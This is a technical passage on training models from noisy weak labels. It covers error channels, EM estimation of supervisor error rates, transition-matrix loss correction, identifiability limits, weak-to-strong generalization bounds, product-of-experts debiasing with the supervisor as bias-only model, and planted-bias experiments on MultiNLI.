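An error channel treats the truth as a definite label that the supervisor sometimes gets wrong. For each true label, it lists the probabilities of the labels that the supervisor might give. Suppose a student thinks an answer is correct with probability *p*, and the supervisor accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{accept}) = a\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-a)\,p + (1-f)(1-p).$$

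Nobody observes whether the answer is correct, so each formula sums over both possibilities. The training loss is the negative log probability of the supervisor's label. After training, one discards the channel and uses *p*. Anthropic's automated researchers also arrived at an error channel.

Take an answer to which the student gives a 0.9 chance of being correct and which the supervisor rejects. If the supervisor accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is correct after all:

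$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.27}{0.35} \approx 0.77 .$$

If the supervisor accepts 95% of correct answers, a rejection is much stronger evidence, and the same calculation gives 0.045/0.125 = 0.36. The student's judgement and the supervisor's label are the same in both cases, so the assumed error rate alone determines whether training treats the answer as probably right or probably wrong.

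The push on the student's log-odds equals this posterior probability minus *p*. Ordinary training uses the label itself instead of the posterior, so a rejection counts as 0.

| Assumed share of correct answers accepted | Probability that the rejected answer is correct | Push on the student's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.21 |
| 95% | 0.36 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.80 |
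| 100% (same as ordinary training) | 0 | −0.90 |

The posterior falls below one half once the assumed acceptance rate exceeds about 91%.

A channel and a product of experts differ most when the student is nearly certain. If the student gives a rejected answer a 0.999 chance of being correct, the push under the 70% channel is only −0.002, because the supervisor rejects 30% of correct answers and this is probably one of them. Under a product of experts whose bias-only model gives "reject" a probability of 0.9, the push is −0.99. No finite error term in the additive model can account for the rejection of an answer that is certainly right, so the student has to become less certain. That favours the channel for questions with definite answers, as long as the student's certainty is justified. If the student is 99.9% sure of a wrong answer, the channel also treats the supervisor's correct rejection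 as an error, and training barely corrects the student.

### Estimating the channel without true labels

The standard way of estimating error rates when nobody knows the truth comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when the patient's true response is unavailable. Their method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between guessing the truth and guessing the error rates. For several supervisors judging the same answers, it works as follows:

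1. Start with a guess at the share of correct answers and at each supervisor's acceptance rates.
2. For every answer, compute the probability that it is correct, given all its labels and the current rates.
3. Re-estimate the rates, counting an answer with probability 0.8 as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a wrong one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, if three supervisors each accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct, an answer that two accept and one rejects is correct with probability 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. A student can be trained in the same loop by using its *p* for each answer in step 2 instead of the overall share of correct answers, then fitting the student to the resulting probabilities.

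EM is less reliable than Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure" suggests, because the likelihood can have several peaks. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the solution is hard to characterise in general. The method also assumes that the supervisors' errors are independent once the true label is known. If the three supervisors in the example were copies of one another, EM would still count their acceptances as three pieces of evidence and give a probability of 0.985, when one supervisor's acceptance justifies only 0.8. The next round of estimation would then rate all three as more accurate than they are. A shared preference for long essays has the same effect on a smaller scale, because the graders agree on the long, weak essays and EM treats their agreement as evidence of quality.

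Loss correction works with a single supervisor and splits the job in two, first estimating the channel and then training with it held fixed. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, write the channel as a matrix *T*, in which each row belongs to a true label and each column to an observed one. Their forward correction passes the student's probabilities through *T* before comparing them with the labels, which gives the loss described above. Their backward correction leaves the probabilities alone and multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of *T*. For the 70% and 20% supervisor,

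$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An accepted answer then contributes 1.6 times the loss for "correct" minus 0.6 times the loss for "wrong". Averaged over the supervisor's mistakes, this weighted loss equals the loss on true labels. Patrini and colleagues prove that if *T* is right and the student is flexible enough, both corrections have the same best solution as training on true labels. The proof requires *T* to have an inverse. With two labels, it has one unless the supervisor accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, in which case its labels contain no information.

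Estimating *T* requires assuming that each class has some "perfect" examples, which are inputs that certainly belong to it. One trains a model on the weak labels without correction and looks at its output on such an input. If an answer is certainly correct and the model predicts that the supervisor accepts it 70% of the time, then 70% must be the acceptance rate for correct answers. In experiments on images and film reviews with artificially flipped labels, the forward correction worked better than the backward one, and estimating *T* was the main obstacle to near-perfect results. The flips depended only on the true class, so the data met the method's central assumption by construction.

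### Error rates that vary with the input

A channel with one pass rate for good essays and one for weak essays can't represent a length bias, so the essay grader's channel needs separate rates for long and short essays. Suppose the grader passes 90% of good essays regardless of length, 70% of weak long essays and 10% of weak short ones. If half of the weak essays are long, the average pass rate for weak essays is 40%. Now suppose the grader passes an essay that the student had given a 0.3 chance of being good before taking the pass into account. With the average rates, the posterior is 0.49 regardless of length. With the correct rates, it is 0.36 for a long essay and 0.79 for a short one. The averaged channel therefore gives the grader's pass too much weight on long essays, where the grader is less reliable, and too little on short ones.

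The general form replaces the matrix *T* with a function *T*(*x*) that gives every input its own matrix. Fitting it is hard because the truth also varies with the input. If long essays pass more often, either more of them are good or the grader is more lenient with them, and pass rates alone can't distinguish the two. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, call *T*(*x*) unidentifiable for this reason and add the assumption that similar inputs have similar error rates. This greatly reduces the number of unknowns, and their method outperformed earlier ones on four synthetic and two real datasets. In the essay example, the assumption still doesn't separate quality from leniency, because long essays resemble one another in both.

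Many methods still use one matrix for all inputs. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes this as the standard assumption and adds that it has worked in practice even where error rates may vary between inputs. One reason may be that moderate errors rarely change which label is more common. If the supervisor accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, it is more likely than not to accept an answer whose chance of being correct is above 0.6, so even an uncorrected student goes wrong only on answers between 0.5 and 0.6. But the grader passes 70% of the weak long essays, so the more common label for those essays is the wrong one.

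Language models used as supervisors seem to make more errors on some classes than on others. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, had Llama-3-70b label SemEval, a dataset of semantic relations. About half of its labels were wrong, but the error rate varied between classes much more than in artificial noise with the same overall error rate, and the confusions followed relationships between the classes. Three language models made similar confusions, so using several as supervisors may add much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

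### Many pairs of truth and error fit the same labels

Suppose the supervisor accepts half of all answers. If it accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, 60% of the answers are correct. If it accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, 40% are correct. Looking at individual answers may not show which pair of rates is right. If the acceptance rate varies from 20% for the worst answers to 70% for the best, the best are certainly correct under the first pair and correct with probability 0.67 under the second. Both pairs fit all the labels equally well. Assuming that some answers are certain to be correct selects the first pair, but the labels don't show that any are.

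The additive model has the same gap, because adding any function *h*(*x*) to the truth term and subtracting it from the error term leaves the sum unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues' result about annotators who overrate an attribute is an example in which *h*(*x*) is the attribute's value.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a stronger version for a machine that tries to learn what people want from what they do. The paper describes a person by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The machine is given a perfect description of the behaviour, π, and nothing else, so more observation can't help. It looks for a pair with *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function fits, because one possible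 planner returns π for every input.

One might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out such artificial pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits lets one compute π in a short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three artificial pairs are almost as simple as that:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
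- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

If the true pair is (*p*, *R*), reversing both parts gives another pair that fits, with about the same complexity and the opposite preferences. The measure of complexity depends on the programming language, and the results hold for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Informal arguments support the claim that the true pair is more complex than the artificial ones, but it remains a conjecture. For example, a realistic planner would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

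The argument also applies to weak labels, with the labels replacing the behaviour, the truth replacing the reward and the error channel replacing the planner. The artificial pairs then correspond to a supervisor whose labels are unrelated to the truth, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Ordinary training treats the supervisor as always right, so the student copies every mistake. A supervisor that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones also produces the same labels as one that accepts 20% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, if the correct and wrong answers are swapped.

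The proof covers inference from behaviour alone. A strong student that learned arithmetic in pretraining has other evidence about which sums are right, and one can test a computer program. For questions of taste, such as which of two polite answers is better, any outside evidence is again somebody's judgement, so the argument applies more strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, which would be impossible without shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will determine the rest.

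### Assumptions about the error, and several supervisors

The mildest useful assumption is that the supervisor is right more often than wrong. This excludes the reversed explanation but doesn't determine whether the supervisor is right 70% or 95% of the time. Economists and machine-learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are otherwise random. That assumption rules out systematic errors, so repeated mistakes in the same direction look like preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two more specific options. The first is to name the bias in advance, such as a habit of overvaluing immediate rewards, and estimate its strength together with the preferences. The second is to start from a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to the data, using cases where the right answer is known. For weak labels, the first corresponds to a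 bias-only model for a named shortcut, and the second to a channel that starts close to error-free.

Additional supervisors can replace some of these assumptions. Consider two possible labels and a single kind of input. Each supervisor has two unknown error rates, and the probability of the true label is one more unknown. One supervisor gives one observable frequency for three unknowns, two give three independent frequencies for five unknowns, and three give seven for seven. This count is consistent with a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), which states that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify *T*(*x*). Labels are "informative" if they depend on the truth strongly enough for the matrix to have full rank. The algebra again requires independent errors.

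That theorem is of limited help for questions with a single right answer. Three labels on one input reveal the channel only if the truth for that kind of input is sometimes one label and sometimes the other. If the input is a particular sum, the truth never varies. Asking supervisors about it repeatedly shows how often they accept the answer, but not whether it is correct. Learning more requires pooling different sums and assuming that the supervisors make errors at the same rate on all of them.

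### Assuming that the strong student already has the ability

Another approach is to make an assumption about the correct outputs rather than describe the supervisor's errors. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) assume that the strong model can already produce the right outputs, and that the weak supervisor only has to indicate which kind to select. In their example, they want to teach a model to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak supervisor, Falcon 7B, answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the style from this answer without learning the factual error.

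For a simplified linear model, they prove a lower bound on the student's expected squared error after training on such labels:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\epsilon_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\epsilon_s^2 + \frac{\eta}{(1+\eta)^2}(1-\alpha)(1-\rho).$$

In this formula, ε_w² is the squared bias of the weak supervisor and ε_s² is that of the strong model before training. η sets how strongly training holds the student to its starting point, α is the share of the desired style in the strong model's usual output, and ρ measures how closely the supervisor matches the target, with 1 for a perfect match. At η = 0, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. If both squared biases and η equal 1, the first two terms add up to 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so more weak labels can't push the error below the bound.

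Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, extend the analysis to a wider family of models and to label refinement. In refinement, one shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples and has it write new labels. A strong model that sees Falcon's pirate answers can pick up the style and still name Paul Newman. They prove that in their framework neither weak training nor refinement converges to the target, whatever the amount of data. Refinement fails because the strong model infers the intended style from flawed examples and sometimes infers the wrong one. If *k* stands for the style, the new labels follow the mixture

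$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k'),$$

where *q* is the intended mixture and *P*(*k* | *x*, *k*′) is the probability that the strong model infers style *k* from examples of style *k*′. This has the form of an error channel, except that the channel now describes the strong model's mistakes about what the supervisor intended. The mistakes become exponentially rare as the styles become easier to tell apart.

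A third procedure does converge, under conditions:

1. Separate the strong model's own outputs into styles.
2. Separate the weak labels into styles and measure how common each one is.
3. Match each style in the weak labels to the most similar style of the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each style with the proportions found in the weak labels.

The weak supervisor's version of each style must be closer to the strong model's version of that style than to its version of any other. An error that makes one style look like another breaks the matching, so the procedure does need an assumption about errors, but only about their size. It must also be mathematically possible to distinguish the styles using samples. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini as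 the strong student, weak training lowered accuracy, while refinement kept accuracy but transferred the style incompletely. A version of the third procedure kept accuracy and transferred the style. A persona is about the easiest case for this procedure, because style and factual content are easy to separate.

These theorems are consistent with the gains that Burns and colleagues measured, because a student can outperform its supervisor without becoming fully accurate. Other theories also predict large gains from plain training on a weak supervisor's labels, under different assumptions about what the student can represent.

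### How many clean labels it takes

If the channel has only two rates, a few true labels are enough to estimate them roughly. Among 50 answers known to be correct, a supervisor with a true acceptance rate of 70% accepts 35 on average, give or take about 3, while one with a rate of 95% accepts about 47. That difference is large enough to choose between posteriors of 0.77 and 0.36. If the rates differ between 40 combinations of length and topic, the same precision in each takes 2,000 correct answers, so each additional way the error can vary requires more true labels.

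Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out when a student needs clean labels and how many it needs. They study supervisors that give scores, with squared error as the loss and a student that is linear in its labels. Such a student removes the part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent, but it also loses any part of the truth that it can't represent. It outperforms its supervisor if the first part is larger than the second. The supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine whether this happens, because the student may be able to represent most of a given total error or very little of it.

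In one example, unlimited weak labels can't show whether training helps. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and let the student be able to use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Two supervisors give the scores 2*u* + *z* + *v* and −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The truth is either ½*u* + *v* or −½*u* − *v*. A student trained on the first supervisor learns 2*u* + *z* in both cases. If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the student's mean squared error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, so training made things worse. If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25, so training helped. The best weights for the two supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case to 3/8 and 5/8 in the second. Because the inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical in both cases, any method for deciding whether training helps without clean labels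 is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Both supervisors include the term *z*, which neither version of the truth contains, so their disagreements don't reveal it either. Li and Cai show in general that disagreements reveal only the differences between supervisors' errors, not the part they have in common. Disagreements therefore don't reveal a length bias that all graders share.

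The missing information is limited, though. To decide whether a student will outperform the mixture of supervisors that trained it, one needs a number of clean labels proportional to the noise in them divided by the square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many. To choose weights for *m* supervisors, the expected loss compared with the best weights is at most

$$\frac{v^2\,(m-1)}{n},$$

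where *n* is the number of clean labels and *v*² bounds their mean square for any input. With ten supervisors and *v*² = 1, a loss of 0.05 takes 180 clean labels, however many features the student uses. Li and Cai also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on *m* and *n*, so no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

With at least three supervisors, even fewer clean labels are needed if each supervisor's score is a multiple of the truth plus an error uncorrelated with what the student learns from the others. Only one number then remains unknown, and the bound becomes *v*²/*n*, or 20 clean labels in the same example. Nobody can verify this independence assumption from unlabelled data, and language models that make similar mistakes probably violate it.

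Once clean labels are available, one could also train on them directly. Li and Cai find that adding weak supervisors helps when clean labels are few compared with the number of features that matter and the best mixture of supervisors captures most of the truth. With plenty of clean labels, the error remaining in that mixture eventually outweighs the benefit of needing fewer labels. All of their experiments are simulations, and a language model whose internal features change during fine-tuning is not linear in its labels, so their label counts show how the need for clean labels grows but not how many a language model would need.

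Clean labels also have to cover the kinds of examples the supervisor gets wrong. If long, weak essays make up 1% of all essays, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. Someone who suspects a length bias can look for such essays and have them marked again. Finding an unsuspected error requires random sampling, which takes many labels when the error is rare.

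## Using the weak supervisor itself as the bias-only model

The simplest proposal is to freeze the weak supervisor and use it as the bias-only model, since it is available even when true labels are scarce. This requires no named cue and no second model. It also avoids most of the extra computation that Mathew objects to in training with a separate bias model, because the supervisor's probabilities already exist as the weak labels.

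A limited literature search found no experiment that directly tests this proposal. The algebra shows that the expected result depends on whether the student trains on the supervisor's probabilities, its definite labels or true labels.

### Training on the supervisor's probabilities

For their language datasets and their preference data, Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's probabilities as weak labels. Write *w* for these probabilities and *p* for the student's. The loss is smallest when the product matches the labels, and *w* is now both the label and one of the two factors:

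$$\frac{p_c\, w_c}{\sum_k p_k\, w_k} = w_c \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

This holds only if *p* is the same for every class, so the best student is uniform. With two classes, it gives each a probability of 0.5 on every example. Dividing the label frequencies by the bias-only model's probabilities gives the same result, since *w*/*w* is 1 for every class. In the additive model, the supervisor's log-odds are *t* + *e*, truth plus error. A bias-only model should supply only *e*, but this one supplies both, so the student has no reason to learn *t*, however accurate the supervisor is.

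An untrained student with uniform output gets no push. A pretrained student may already favour the right answer, and training then removes that preference. Suppose the student gives a correct answer probability 0.9 and the supervisor gives it 0.8, which is also the training target. The normalised product is 0.97, which is above the target, so the push on the student's log-odds is −0.17. If the supervisor gives the same answer only 0.3, the push is −0.49. In both cases, the push reaches zero only when the student's probability falls to 0.5.

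Stopping early can help in ordinary weak-to-strong training, because the student's accuracy often rises before it starts to overfit to the supervisor's errors. It can't help here, because the loss never rewards learning the task, and a constant output is about the easiest thing for a model to learn. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that guesses at random between two labels scores 50%, a PGR of −0.5. Multiplying the supervisor back in at test time raises the PGR to 0, because combining a uniform student with the supervisor gives the supervisor's own predictions.

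The loss can also include an ordinary cross-entropy term, which *Learning from others' mistakes* gives a weight of 0.3. With that weight, when the supervisor assigns a label a probability of 0.8, the best student assigns it 0.60 instead of 0.50. The student is then a less confident copy of the supervisor and makes the same decision on every input.

### Training on the supervisor's definite labels

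For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's most probable move as the weak label. With definite labels, a uniform student no longer fits perfectly, so the student does learn something. While it is untrained, the product equals the supervisor's probabilities, and the push on the labelled class is

$$1 - w_y ,$$

where *w*ᵧ is the supervisor's confidence, the probability that it gives to its own label. The push is 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.4 at a confidence of 0.6. In ordinary training with two classes, both labels would get a push of 0.5.

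A calibrated supervisor is wrong on 5% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.95 and on 40% of those it gives with confidence 0.6. The push on a label therefore equals the probability that the label is wrong. If the supervisor gives 80 labels with confidence 0.95 and 20 with confidence 0.6, then 4 of the first group and 8 of the second are wrong. These wrong labels make up 12% of the total and would supply 12% of the push in ordinary training, but they supply 28% when the supervisor is the bias-only model.

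The calibration assumption seems reasonable here. Burns and colleagues used the supervisor to label examples it had not trained on, and they describe these weak labels as "typically well-calibrated". They also tried the opposite emphasis, training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Favouring confident labels therefore helps only sometimes, at best, but that is no reason to favour unconfident ones.

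The emphasis on unconfident labels can even reverse what the student learns. Consider a group of correct answers that look alike to the student. The supervisor accepts 80% of them with confidence 0.95 and rejects the other 20% with confidence 0.6. Ordinary training teaches the student to give each answer a 0.8 probability of being correct, so it accepts them all. With the supervisor in the product, the acceptances push the untrained student up by an average of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the rejections push it down by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The student ends up at about 0.39 and rejects every answer in the group. A supervisor can be calibrated over a whole dataset and still behave like this in one part of it. If every group had the same error rate at each confidence level, the net push would favour the right answer, but it would start at about a seventh of its strength in ordinary training.

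A student flexible enough to fit every label eventually copies them all, and it is then most confident where the supervisor was least reliable. For the product to give a label a probability of 0.99, the student has to give it 0.84 where the supervisor's confidence is 0.95, and 0.985 where the supervisor's confidence is 0.6.

On datasets with correct labels, the main model learns to avoid the shortcut from examples where the bias-only model is confident and wrong. *Learning from others' mistakes* confirms that MultiNLI contains such examples. When the supervisor provides the labels, there are none, because its predictions always match them. Product-of-experts training can then only push the student towards the supervisor's label, weakly or strongly.

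### Training on true labels

Training the same product on true labels teaches the student a correction to the supervisor, because the student's best log-odds are the true log-odds minus the supervisor's. Suppose an answer is correct with probability 0.9, given everything in the input, and the supervisor assigns it 0.8. The true odds are 9 and the supervisor's are 4, so the student's best odds are 9/4 = 2.25, a probability of about 0.69.

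| True probability that the answer is correct | Supervisor | Student alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The product is right in every row, but the student by itself is often wrong. In the third row, the supervisor is only slightly overconfident in accepting an answer that is probably correct, yet the student by itself rejects that answer.

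The nearest published evidence comes from *Learning from others' mistakes*, which trained BERT (110 million parameters) in a product with smaller models, all on MultiNLI's true labels. With the largest of these, at 41.4 million parameters, BERT alone scored 28% on MultiNLI, below the one third expected from guessing. On HANS, it got 97% of the examples right where word overlap misleads and 3% where overlap goes with entailment. We would expect these results if BERT had learned to oppose the smaller model's predictions. The smaller model's overconfidence may have contributed, because it had trained on the same examples and probably fitted them better than new ones. Clark and colleagues warn against such overfitting, though they consider most bias-only models too simple for it to matter. A supervisor is more complex than those models, so the true labels should come from examples it has not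 seen.

Whether to discard the supervisor afterwards depends on how it will do on new data. He et al. define dataset bias as a change in how a cue relates to the label between training and test, when the cue occurs in both. The word "not" fits this definition, but a supervisor that gets 80% of the answers right in both training and use does not. *Guide the Learner* compares the words that the two models rely on, as well as their outputs, to avoid losing helpful examples. That concern applies to most examples here, because discarding a supervisor that is usually right also discards everything it got right.

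So with true labels, it is usually better to keep the supervisor in the product at test time. The combination then depends on the supervisor's errors staying the same as in training. If a grader favors length more strongly as essays get longer, and the new essays are longer than any in training, the student's learned correction may be too small.

If true labels were available for all examples, one could train the student on them directly. The product is attractive when true labels are few and the correction is simpler than the task. If a grader's only fault is a fixed bonus for long essays, the correction is a single number. Fifty essays might be enough to estimate that number roughly, but learning to judge essays from so few examples is much harder.

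### Four repairs and what they assume

Training a product of experts on weak labels requires a bias-only model that contains the supervisor's error *e* and as little as possible of the truth *t*. There are several ways to look for one.

Another model, smaller than the supervisor and trained on the weak labels, can serve as the bias-only model. This assumes that the supervisor's errors are easier to learn than the task. Take the long, weak essays with *t* = −0.8 and *e* = 1.5, which the grader passes with probability 0.67. If the smaller model learns 80% of the error and 20% of the truth, the student is left with −0.64 + 0.30 = −0.34. It then passes these essays with probability 0.42, which corrects the grader. If the smaller model instead learns 20% of the error and 80% of the truth, the student is left with −0.16 + 1.20 = 1.04. It then passes them with probability 0.74, which makes it more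 lenient than the grader.

A preference for length is probably easier to learn than essay quality. A small language model's errors are less promising targets, because they come from a lack of ability. A still smaller model would mostly get the easy questions right, so it would remove the easy part of the truth from the student's training and leave the hard questions, on which the supervisor's labels are least reliable. The published experiments with small bias-only models used datasets with correct labels, so they don't test this assumption.

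A bias-only model that sees only a suspected cue, such as word count, can't learn much of what makes a label correct. This approach assumes that someone has identified the right cue and that the cue should have no effect on the label. If it should have some effect, the bias-only model will absorb that valid signal along with the supervisor's error.

Changing the cue can separate the supervisor's error from its valid judgment. If padding an essay with empty sentences raises the supervisor's log-odds of a pass by 0.6, all of that rise is error, since the padding did not improve the essay. This method needs no true labels, but it works only for cues that can be changed without changing the right answer.

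**A model fitted to known errors.** With a small trusted set, meaning examples whose true labels are known, the correction from the previous section becomes a tool for training on the weak labels:

1. On the trusted set, train a simple correction model in a product with the frozen supervisor. It learns *t* minus the supervisor's log-odds, which is −*e*.
2. Reverse the sign of its log-odds to get *e*.
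3. Use the result as the bias-only model while training the student on the supervisor's probabilities for the large unlabelled set.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the student alone.

If the true probability is 0.9 and the supervisor assigns 0.8, the correction is 0.69 and its reverse is 0.31. Multiplying a student's 0.9 by the reverse and renormalizing gives 0.8, which matches the weak label, so the student learns the truth. Correcting the weak labels and then training in the ordinary way has the same optimum if the student is flexible enough, so the product has no advantage in principle once the error is known.

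This repair assumes that the trusted set covers the supervisor's errors, that the correction model can learn them from few examples, and that somebody can supply the true labels. Liu and Alahi (2024) write in *Co-Supervised Learning* that even a tiny relabelled set can show how common the errors are and how they are structured, but they consider relabelling less viable for models more capable than any available supervisor. Their own method, tested on image recognition, uses the latest version of the student as the best available substitute for the truth and filters the weak labels by how well supervisor and student agree. This avoids the need for true labels but assumes that the student is already a good judge of the supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI argues that checking whether the student has generalised as intended requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision in any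 case. Some of the trusted labels from that signal could also be used for the correction, provided that others are kept for the test.

**A learned weight.** Learned-mixin raises the bias-only model's probabilities to a power *g* that the main model chooses for each input. If the supervisor's probabilities are also the labels, the best student for a given weight is

$$p_c \propto w_c^{\,1-g}.$$

When the supervisor's probability is 0.8, the student's is 0.67 at weight *g* = 0.5, 0.50 at *g* = 1 and 0.20 at *g* = 2. All three fit the labels perfectly, so the labels don't determine *g*. The student copies every decision of the supervisor when *g* is below 1 and reverses every decision, including the correct ones, when *g* is above 1. The entropy penalty makes this worse because it favours large weights, and therefore reversal.

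In an experiment with a planted cue, Clark and colleagues found that the learned weight dropped to zero where the cue was uninformative. This was possible because the dataset's true labels showed where the cue failed. A supervisor's errors can't be identified from its own labels, so this repair also requires a trusted set, or at least labels from another source.

### The product confidence loss

Burns and colleagues did test a loss that multiplies the weak and strong models' probabilities, which makes it easy to mistake for the proposal above. In their product confidence loss, the product is the target:

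$$q_c = \frac{p_c\, w_c}{\sum_k p_k\, w_k}, \qquad L = -\sum_c q_c \ln p_c .$$

The product confidence loss treats *q* as fixed when computing the gradient, so training moves the student towards the product. In a product of experts, training instead moves the product towards the labels. Agreement from the supervisor therefore strengthens the student's answer under the product confidence loss, but makes that answer unnecessary in a product of experts.

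The table shows the push on the student's log-odds for one answer, with the supervisor's probabilities as the weak labels.

| Student | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Supervisor as bias-only model | Product confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.60 | −0.49 | −0.11 |

The last two columns add up to the ordinary push in every row, because

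$$w - p = (w - q) + (q - p).$$

The two methods thus keep complementary parts of ordinary training. The product confidence loss keeps the part that teaches an undecided student and drops the part that pulls a confident student back when it goes beyond its supervisor.

In preliminary experiments, the product confidence loss consistently beat ordinary training on two language tasks, but it did poorly compared with the team's main confidence loss, which mixes the weak labels with the student's own hard decisions. Burns and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and did not tune each method optimally. The main loss sets a threshold from the other examples in the batch, which is practical only for classification with few classes. The product needs no such threshold, so they think it might extend to tasks where the model writes text.

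The formula suggests why the gain might be limited. In log-odds, the target is the student's output plus the supervisor's, so it is always closer than the student's output to the label the supervisor prefers. A student at 0.99 that disagrees with a supervisor at 0.3 gets a push of only −0.01, compared with −0.69 in ordinary training. The student can therefore keep its answer for a long time, whether it is right or wrong. With unlimited training on the same input, it would still become certain of the supervisor's label.

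Burns and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the two probabilities instead of the product, but it gave no improvement. Its target lies halfway between the student and the supervisor in log-odds, so training stops moving the student only when the student matches the supervisor exactly, as in ordinary training.

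## Experiments with biases planted in the training data

When a debiased model still makes mistakes on a natural dataset, the training method may be the cause, or the bias-only model may have missed part of the shortcut. Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting a bias. They add an artificial cue to the data, decide how often it agrees with the label, and build a bias-only model that reads only that cue. They then test the main model on examples where the cue is random. A reference model trained on data where the cue is random shows how well the main model could have done.

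### A token that usually gives the label away

Clark and colleagues planted cues in MultiNLI in three ways. In the first dataset, every hypothesis starts with a token, "0", "1" or "2", that stands for one of the labels and matches the correct label 80% of the time. The bias-only model predicts the label from this token alone. The main model is a recurrent network that reads both sentences, including the token.

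The table shows the results for all three datasets. The first number in each cell is the accuracy in percent when the token is random, and the second is the accuracy when the token behaves as it did in training.

| Training method | Token usually matches the label | Token usually rules a label out | Token reliable in only some examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
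| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Reference (random token in training) | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

The difference between the two numbers in a cell shows how much the model relies on the token. On the first dataset, it is about 17 points after ordinary training and 5 after product-of-experts training. With a random token, product-of-experts training recovers 72% of the accuracy that ordinary training loses compared with the reference.

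In theory, the difference should have fallen to zero. The token is independent of the sentences once the label is known, the three labels are about equally common, and a bias-only model with only three possible inputs should be easy to calibrate. The conditions of the derivation from Bayes' rule therefore hold, at least approximately, and most of the remaining 5 points probably come from the training itself. The best main model ignores the token, but a network trained for a limited time on limited data may not learn to do so. Even a complete bias-only model therefore removes most of a shortcut but not all of it. Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty reduced the difference to about 1 point, though this result is probably too favorable because the penalty was tuned on test scores.

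### A token that rules a label out

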